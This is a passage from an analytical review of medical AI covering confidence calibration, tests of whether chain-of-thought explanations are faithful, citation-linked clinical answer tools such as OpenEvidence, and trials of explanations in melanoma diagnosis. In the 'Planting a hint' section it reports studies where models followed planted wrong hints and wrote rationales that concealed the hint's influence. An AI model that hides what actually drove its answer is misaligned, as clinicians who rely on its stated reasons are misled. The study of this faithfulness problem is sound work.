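| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but had a larger calibration error. The error also varied between specialties, from an average of 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions in each specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of a few points by chance, so calibration for skin disease may be close to ideal. Chance is less likely to explain the error for social and preventive medicine.

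A confidence score can have a low calibration error without helping a doctor decide which answers to check. A model that is right 89% of the time could write "89%" after every answer and have no calibration error.

Multiple-choice exam questions always include the right answer, but a patient may have a condition that nobody has listed. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without the right answer among the options. When it was included, GPT-5 answered 83% of 500 MedMCQA questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 81%. GPT-4o answered 78% correctly and stated an average confidence of 91%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell to 69%. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, with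 an average confidence of 86%.

GPT-5's confidence fell far too little, since none of the remaining diagnoses or treatments was the official answer. But "insufficient information" was not quite the right response either, because the question still contained all its clinical details. For example, if a question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and the researchers remove acetazolamide from the options, dexamethasone is still a reasonable choice.

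Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, and criticised the models for remaining as confident as before. The unchanged confidence is weaker evidence of a fault, because the clinical details had not changed and accuracy stayed about the same, so good calibration required little change in confidence.

### When repeated answers agree

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 confidence methods of all three kinds, using Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1. The models had to name a diagnosis without multiple-choice options. Agreement between repeated answers best separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones on cases adapted from US licensing questions, where stated confidence did poorly. Stated confidence did best on two sets of conversations between doctors and patients. One token-based method had an AUROC of 0.77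 on the licensing cases but 0.50 on one of the sets of conversations, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to a consultation.

Two of their examples show how the alternatives fail. In one, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a name it writes in five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the rest were easy to predict once it was written. The average probability of the five tokens was therefore 75%, which mostly measured how predictable the spelling was. In the other example, the patient had only a fever. The model answered "flu" almost every time because flu is common, although a cold or pneumonia would have fitted just as well.

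Confidence estimated from how often a model's repeated answers agree can also be too high. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that repeated answers to difficult clinical problems from OpenAI's o1, a Gemini model and two DeepSeek models agreed more often than they were correct. For questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence, and that no way of wording the request consistently improved calibration.

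Ren and colleagues propose a method that may produce better confidence scores. It looks up the typical symptoms of the suggested diagnosis and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms were missing. The model still writes the final number, but a doctor can check the list it is based on.

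*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal calculations contain a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is correct, but that this estimate is almost unrelated to the written confidence score. Adjusting the written score to match the internal estimate made calibration four to seven times better. This adjustment requires access to the model's internal values, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot normally doesn't have.

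### Planting a hint

Researchers had started testing chains of thought outside medicine by 2023. Turpin and colleagues added cues that pushed models towards a particular answer, for example by putting the correct answer to every sample question in the same position. The models' reasoning justified the resulting answers without mentioning the cue. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that how much the final answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

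*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on 100 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. This time, the position of the answers in the sample questions had little effect, but adding a sentence such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" had a large effect, even when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
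| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

This is strong evidence that many of the explanations were unfaithful. The researchers had added only the hint, and it changed most of the answers, yet two of the models wrote medical arguments that didn't mention it. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did.

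The hints were blunter than anything in a normal patient record, and developers train these models to take users' statements seriously. Still, a referral letter that says "probably gastroenteritis" could have a similar effect. If the model adopts that diagnosis and supports it with the patient's symptoms, a doctor may count the letter and the model as two independent opinions. A doctor could make the same mistake with a sepsis score that had risen because a colleague ordered antibiotics. The *MedOmni-45°* benchmark (2025) tests models with misleading medical prompts and scores them on accuracy, on resisting the suggestion and on whether their reasoning is faithful.

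### Changing or removing a fact

Researchers can also alter a fact in the question. Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question, then blanked out the quoted passages in the question one at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

They add that removing a step improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading. They compared the share of removals that corrected a wrong answer with the share that made a right answer wrong. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers, so a few lucky changes could produce a high rate. When the quotations were missing, overall accuracy fell by two points for ChatGPT-5, one for Claude and five for Gemini.

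A model's answer may still be right after a detail in the question changes, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, therefore checked the reasoning as well as the answer. They changed a clinical detail, such as the patient's age or the severity of a condition, in questions they gave to 14 models, most of them fairly small. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

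In one case, the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in the question. Llama-3.1-8B still chose acetazolamide, and its reasoning was still about the acute condition. That reasoning is faulty whether or not acetazolamide is a defensible answer, because the question was now about the chronic condition.

Many of the other cases are less clear. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A faithful explanation can also omit a detail, such as the patient's age, if it played no part in the answer. The 72.9% therefore includes cases where a model overlooked a relevant fact as well as cases where it correctly ignored an irrelevant one.

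Xu and colleagues have better evidence that the written reasoning contributed little to the models' accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the reasoning, and it was no worse when they didn't ask for any. This finding applies to multiple-choice questions that the models could often answer from memory. Reasoning may matter more for a patient with a long and contradictory history.

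### A newborn in "Right Answer, Wrong Reason"

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. They used three measures:

- The Explanation Stability Index is the average similarity between the explanations a model writes when asked the same question ten times.
- The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited clinical concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer.
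- The Perturbation Stability Score is the share of three rewordings of the question that leave the answer unchanged.

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect in which a single large vessel leaves the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what an evaluation would most likely find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, reasoning that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause all these problems. It cited five concepts, which the researchers removed one at a time.

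| Concept removed | Answer | Counted as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual facial features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed | Necessary |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Necessary |
| Low parathyroid function | Changed | Necessary |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the Causal Faithfulness Score is 0.6. Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts rationalisations added after the decision.

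Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of cited concepts were necessary across all questions and models. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Answers that stayed the same when the researchers repeated the question also scored lower. They conclude that models may reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

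### Why correct answers may score lower

The newborn case shows why this conclusion is doubtful. The facial features and the heart defect both point to DiGeorge syndrome, so a good doctor might well give the same answer without one of these clues, even if they had considered it when it was present.

Suppose a model diagnoses DiGeorge syndrome whenever a baby has at least two of three findings: a small jaw, a cleft palate and this heart defect. If a baby has all three, the model cites all three in its explanation. Removing any one leaves two, so the diagnosis doesn't change and the score is 0, even though the explanation names exactly the facts the model used. If a baby has only two, removing either one changes the diagnosis and the score is 1. The model applies the same rule to both babies, and the first explanation scores lower only because the evidence for the diagnosis is stronger.

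Models are presumably correct more often when the evidence is strong, so correct answers would tend to have lower scores even if every explanation were faithful. This would also explain why scores were lower for consistent answers and easy questions. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be too low because removing a concept can leave other clues in place or fail to remove what the model already knows.

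The score can also be too high, because some answers change for no medical reason. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence. The difference could easily be chance, so the first figure is not good evidence of gender bias.

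Bolla and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. The last column shows how often a model's answer differed from its usual one when the researchers repeated the question.

| Model | Changed after removal of a cited concept | Changed after rewording | Changed on repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | 8% |
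| MedGemma | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For the first three models, removing a cited concept changed the answer more often than rewording the question did, so at least some of those concepts probably mattered. For GLM-4.7 and MiniMax, the two rates were about the same. OpenBioLLM changed its answer far more often after rewording, which kept all the medical facts, than after removing a concept, so its 28% is not evidence that it used the concepts it cited. The comparison is imperfect because rewording a whole question changes more words than removing one concept, and Yang and colleagues found that answers change more often when more words are altered.

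The newborn case has the same problem, since GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer after one of the three rewordings. DiGeorge syndrome, the model's own conclusion, does not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the question. They still counted the concept as necessary because the answer changed.

Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Much of this difference may come from naming the same finding in different ways rather than from reaching the same answers for different reasons, because even repeated runs of a single model shared only 3% to 13% of their concepts.

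The study shows that a doctor can't assume the answer depended on every fact the model cites, but it doesn't establish that correct answers have less faithful explanations. A fairer test would remove related clues together and compare each removal with a rewording of similar length. It would make this comparison separately for correct and incorrect answers.

### Predicting a model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model predicts heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, its explanation should have mentioned age.

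The researchers gave each model a short description of a person, for example a man in his forties with chest pain, a flat segment on his heart tracing and normal cholesterol. The model predicted whether he had heart disease and explained its answer. A second AI model then guessed the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

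The measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. A gain of 100% means the predictor is always right with the explanation, and a negative gain means the explanation makes its guesses worse.

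Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Three of the datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%, equivalent to an increase in accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points. Averaged over the models, the gain was largest for diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

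Part of the benefit could come from any sensible explanation. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example) that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the substitutes. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points across the five model families and was statistically significant in each.

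Models' explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the models that an outsider lacks. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. This may be because most of these models weigh age, chest pain and heart tracings in similar ways, so one model's explanation is also largely true of another. Or the predictor may benefit from any reminder of which features matter in heart disease. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

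### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies measure different things, so both sets of measurements can be correct. Bolla and colleagues test whether the answer depends on each cited fact by itself. Mayne and colleagues test whether the explanation as a whole helps predict other answers. If the model in the example explained that it requires two of three findings, an observer could predict its answer in every case. The explanation's gain would be 100%, but its Causal Faithfulness Score for a baby with all three findings would still be 0.

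The studies also used different models and material. Bolla and colleagues used long exam questions full of overlapping clues, while Mayne and colleagues mostly used short lists of features with a yes-or-no answer, which make it easier to state what affected the answer. Applying both measures to the same models and patients would show how much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

Mayne and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the evidence from tests with planted hints either. Their patient descriptions contained no misleading suggestions, so an explanation could be informative about ordinary cases and still leave out the influence of a referral letter. They regard such tests as less and less useful because newer models are harder to mislead, but the three commercial models that Afolabi and colleagues tested still followed at least 74% of the wrong hints.

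Even the best gain, 37%, left almost two-thirds of the predictor's mistakes uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. For breast cancer, these misleading explanations were 83% more likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The predictors were also AI models, so the study doesn't show that the explanations would help doctors predict a model's behaviour, let alone make better decisions.

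A doctor reading a single rationale has no direct way to tell whether it is misleading. In a preliminary analysis, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to be more informative when the model stated higher confidence. But a model can also state high confidence in a wrong answer, so its stated confidence would be a poor guide to which explanations to believe.

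## Medical answer tools that link to their sources

A doctor may be able to check whether a rationale is true even without knowing whether it describes the model's reasoning. Some answer tools make this easier by linking their statements to published papers and guidelines. The links also help a doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation, which matters in US law.

OpenEvidence is the main example of these tools. It is free for licensed American clinicians, and drug and medical-device companies fund it through advertising. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), clinicians used it during nearly 27 million patient encounters in April 2026. In about 60% of searches, a doctor describes a patient and asks what to do. By July it had more than 690,000 verified physician users, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence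 launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

### How the tool produces an answer

These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of medical literature for passages related to the doctor's question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with numbered references. OpenEvidence licenses content from journals such as *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Its staff told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it draws only on trusted sources, while a general chatbot might also draw on Reddit.

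OpenEvidence claims that every answer is "sourced, cited, and grounded" in peer-reviewed literature. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, credits it with "full transparency into source citations" in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*. According to Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026), chief executive Daniel Nadler calls it a search engine, not an "answer engine". But OpenEvidence also writes the conclusion that a search engine would leave doctors to draw from reading the papers themselves.

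### Whether the source supports the statement

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The article argues that an ordinary list of references often answers only the first.

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and did not confirm any as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the answers.

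Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether sources support a model's answers. GPT-4 wrote a question from each of 1,200 web pages, taken equally from the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source listed for that answer.

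A statement counted as supported if any of the answer's sources contained the necessary information. This rule is lenient because a doctor who followed the link beside a statement might find nothing relevant there. To check GPT-4's judgement, three doctors assessed 284 pairs, each made up of a statement and a source. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average.

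Between about 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one unsupported statement. Models without web access often invented links, and only 40% to 70% of their links worked. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one.

These figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. A sample of GPT-4's answers without web search contained between four and five statements per answer. If its answers with web search were of similar length and the unsupported statements were spread at random, only about a fifth of answers would have been fully supported, but more than half were. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the others in that answer.

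Wu and colleagues tested models from January 2024, but more recent audits have also found weak support from cited sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google, whose AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

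AI Overviews are for the public, so the percentages may not apply to a tool for doctors. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the developers of a system for rare diseases used GPT-4.1 to compare 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts cited for them. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the rest, the abstracts were on the right topic but did not state the claim. The developers emphasise that 99% of the claims were not contradicted, but a doctor who opens a source is looking for support. The full papers may have supported more of the claims.

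There seems to be no comparable percentage for OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, found no fabricated citations but reported "interpretive errors despite accurate citations".

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the statements. Good support doesn't establish that an answer is right, because the answer may repeat a poor web page, and a statement can be true even if its sources don't support it.

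### A real trial with different patients

Suppose a doctor treating an 84-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and severe kidney disease asks an answer tool whether a certain blood thinner prevents strokes. The tool answers that the drug reduces strokes by a third and links to a large randomised trial. The trial is real and reports that result, but its patients had an average age of 66, and it excluded anyone with severe kidney disease.

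The table shows invented results per 1,000 patients over two years. The last two columns show the results if patients like this woman start with higher risks and the drug changes those risks by the same proportions as in the trial.

| Event | Trial patients without drug | Trial patients with drug | Patients like her without drug | Patients like her with drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stroke | 60 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
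| Serious bleeding | 20 | 30 | 100 | 150 |

In the trial, the drug prevented 20 strokes and caused 10 serious bleeds. Among patients like her, it would prevent 30 strokes but cause 50 serious bleeds. Even this estimate may be too favourable, because failing kidneys could clear the drug more slowly and increase the bleeding further. The trial included no patients like her, so its results can't show whether this happens.

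SourceCheckup would count the statement about strokes as supported. To find the problem, the doctor would have to open the paper and look for the list of excluded patients, which may not be in the abstract. Some doctors do ask who took part in a trial. The OpenEvidence queries collected for *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) include one about the share of patients in a rectal cancer trial who had a particular stage of disease.

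The doctor's country can matter too. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran searches on ten common conditions, stating their location each time. They rated about 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but results for American locations matched management guidelines better than results for other locations.

### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, which labels the quality of the evidence behind an answer. The company says EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, the framework behind most major clinical guidelines. Fierce Healthcare describes the labels as follows.

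| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
| --- | --- |
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes or indirect measures of benefit |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
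| D | Case reports, laboratory research or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

According to Nadler, the software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, taking into account how consistent they are and how directly they apply to the question.

This adds information that a reference list lacks, since a link to a case report looks much like a link to a large trial. Whether it would help the 84-year-old depends partly on what her doctor types. If the question mentions her age and kidney disease, the software could lower the grade because the trial applies to her only indirectly. If the doctor asks only whether the drug prevents strokes, an A could be the correct grade for that question but still mislead the doctor about this patient.

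The company also says the feature grades "the evidence, not the answers", so an answer that misreports an excellent trial could carry an A. A strong guideline recommendation can also earn an A, although guideline panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence.

OpenEvidence calls the feature "a starting point". There seems to be no independent test of the grades yet. Specialists in evidence review could run one by grading the same questions without seeing the software's grades.

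### What the references leave hidden

A reference list doesn't show why the software chose those papers or what it left out. Suppose seven good trials have tested a treatment, and only three found a benefit. An answer could cite just those three and describe each correctly. The doctor would discover the omission only by knowing the field or doing another search. If the software never retrieved the other four trials, they could not lower the evidence grade.

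OpenEvidence labels references that are highly relevant, from top journals or new, according to its page *Why Was This Source Cited?* These labels explain why a paper is on the list, but not why another is missing. A doctor also cannot tell from the list whether advertising influenced it. Outside checks are harder because librarians, who often assess medical search tools, do not get access, according to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*.

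Systems can choose very different sources, even when the same company runs them. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's overviews cited 44.4% of the pages that its ordinary search ranked in the top five for the same questions.

The list also doesn't show whether the model drew its answer from the papers or wrote the answer first and found matching papers afterwards. Alu (2026) argues in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* that existing tools typically attach evidence after the reasoning. The article is conceptual, and Alu didn't test this for OpenEvidence or any other product.

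Researchers could test whether an answer comes from the source it cites by altering a retrieved paper. If a trial reports that a drug reduces deaths by 15%, they could change the figure to 5% in the copy the model receives and ask the question again. If the answer still gives 15% and cites the altered paper, the figure must have come from elsewhere, such as the model's training. This is the same kind of test as changing the ward code on the kidney screen.

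A citation added after the answer is written can still be useful, because a paper that supports the statement gives the doctor a reason to believe it, however the model arrived at it. But software that looks for papers to match a finished answer is more likely to pass over trials that contradict it.

### Physicians' ratings of answers with sources

Feng and colleagues asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models, without telling them which was which. The 620 questions came from OpenEvidence's users. The table shows how often physicians preferred OpenEvidence minus how often they preferred the other model, in percentage points.

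| Quality | Text only | Text with citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 25 | 36 |
| Source quality | 39 | 59 |
| Ease of verification | 26 | 60 |

OpenEvidence's lead was large, but the source ratings reflect physicians' impressions more than whether the sources supported the answers. About two-thirds of the physicians saw no citations but still rated the quality of the sources. The median comparison took about two minutes, which leaves little time to read two answers and open papers. Physicians also agreed only slightly better than chance about which answer was easier to verify.

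OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, although outside researchers analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey. OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a public collection made by OpenAI, but by a smaller margin (14 points for accuracy).

A study in *Nature Medicine* reached the opposite conclusion. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias. Spichak (2026) reports that they had released sample questions but not the full set. Feng and colleagues point out that this study used 12 physicians from one institution and took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system. So in both studies, the questions came from users of one of the products that performed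 better. Doctors may ask different tools different kinds of questions, so each study's findings could hold for the users whose questions it tested.

### Whether doctors open the sources

A citation's main benefit depends on someone reading it. There seem to be no published figures on how often doctors open the papers that OpenEvidence cites, although the company could presumably count clicks. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote Feng and colleagues' study, is analysing 90 million of the tool's queries, but a query doesn't show what the doctor read afterwards.

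Checking every reference would be impractical. The answers that Lotan and colleagues examined averaged 33 references. At one minute per reference, a doctor would need more than half an hour to check one answer.

Clinicians' reports of their own habits are only indirect evidence of whether they check linked sources. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 67% of medical students and residents who used AI said they compared its output with textbooks or other validated sources most of the time or always. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed 56 health professionals who regularly used AI, mostly for letters and discharge summaries. On average, they said they checked 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted it more reported checking less. People may overstate how carefully they check, and proofreading a letter is different from opening a trial report to verify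 an answer.

Links may increase trust in a tool. Some primary care doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said checking references gave them a sense of security. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations substantially more when each claim had its own link to a guideline than when they saw traditional explanations. If doctors who trust a tool more also check it less, visible links could lead them to check sources less often.

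An experiment could measure this by giving doctors answers in which some links lead to real papers that don't support the statement, or to trials that excluded patients like theirs. The researchers would record who opened the links, who noticed the mismatch and who changed the treatment. They would also need a group that saw the same answers without links, to find out whether the links made doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer.

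## Trials of explanations in skin diagnosis and radiology

Only a few trials have tested what reasons add to an AI's diagnosis from an image, by comparing the diagnosis alone with the same kind of diagnosis plus reasons. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, covers 20 studies. Fifteen did not mention explanations, two showed them to users, and none tested whether the explanations changed a decision.

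### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built software that distinguishes melanoma from nevi (harmless moles) in magnified photographs. Fourteen dermatologists marked visual characteristics, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, in 3,611 images. A neural network learned to detect these characteristics, and the software diagnoses melanoma if the network finds at least two that are typical of it. The screen lists the characteristics, outlines where the network found them and shows how strong the evidence is.

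For a melanoma, this is more faithful than most explanations, because the diagnosis follows from the characteristics by a simple rule, although how the network detects each characteristic is still hidden. It is less faithful for a nevus, because the rule counts only melanoma characteristics. "Nevus" therefore means that the software found fewer than two of them, whatever else the screen lists. For nevi, the screen most often listed "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, which barely explains the diagnosis. One of the dermatologists had chosen that label for most of the nevi.

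The study had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists. They diagnosed the same 14 lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone the first time, with the AI's diagnosis the second time, and with both the diagnosis and the explanation the third time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a participant identified correctly.

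| Average result | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis clearly helped. The explanation added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance, but it raised participants' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%.

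Greater trust may not have improved accuracy because, with the explanation, participants accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses as well as more of its correct ones, and the two changes partly cancelled out. By a rough calculation, they accepted about 80% of its correct diagnoses without the explanation and 82% with it. The increase for wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 81%, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answer.

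Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the AI. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their trust at 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't. Their trust was no different when the screen showed strong evidence (6.95) than when it showed weak evidence (6.96), even though the researchers had calibrated the underlying confidence scores with temperature scaling.

### What studies of trust measure

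Trust is nevertheless a common measure of success. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed the research up to March 2023 and found ten studies with practising clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five and had no effect in three. In the other two, the effect varied with the form of the explanation. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two physicians. The larger review by Ud Din and colleagues found a similar tendency for medical images, where explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it.

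In one study that Rosenbacke describes, 41 practitioners made decisions about chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones. Interviews by the same research team suggest this was because some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, while others looked for details that confirmed what they already thought.

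### The eye-tracking study

A second melanoma study did find that diagnoses improved with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 lesions, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is statistically significant but equals only about half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 lesions.

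The researchers suggest that the result was better because participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, the AI was more accurate, and the screen showed only the explanation that the software rated as most certain. The gains in the two studies differ by only 1.9 points, and a difference that small could also easily arise by chance between studies of this size.

The fixed order is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the explanations second, on lesions they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain may come from practice. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians have poor memories for medical images. That makes them less likely to have remembered particular lesions, but they could still have improved at the task or got used to the software. A group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have shown how much people improve without explanations.

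The new software's explanations were also less faithful than the old software's. To improve the network's accuracy, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics. These outputs share most of the network, so they will often agree, but the diagnosis is no longer derived from the characteristics on the screen. If the explanations did improve users' accuracy, they did so with a weaker connection to the model's decision.

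Eye tracking counted fixations, the times a dermatologist's gaze settled on a point. With the AI's diagnosis alone, dermatologists made 14 fixations per image when they agreed with the AI and 20 when they disagreed. With explanations, they made 17 and 23. Dermatologists therefore looked harder at images when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the phases with and without explanations.

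### Four displays for lay people

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant to one kind of display, which avoided the problem of a fixed order. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or nevi, with and without AI. The AI was right about ten of the 12 for every participant.

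One group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table shows how much each display changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
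| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a display in the table helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. This suggests that the explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. Written explanations did better overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, people would do better with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

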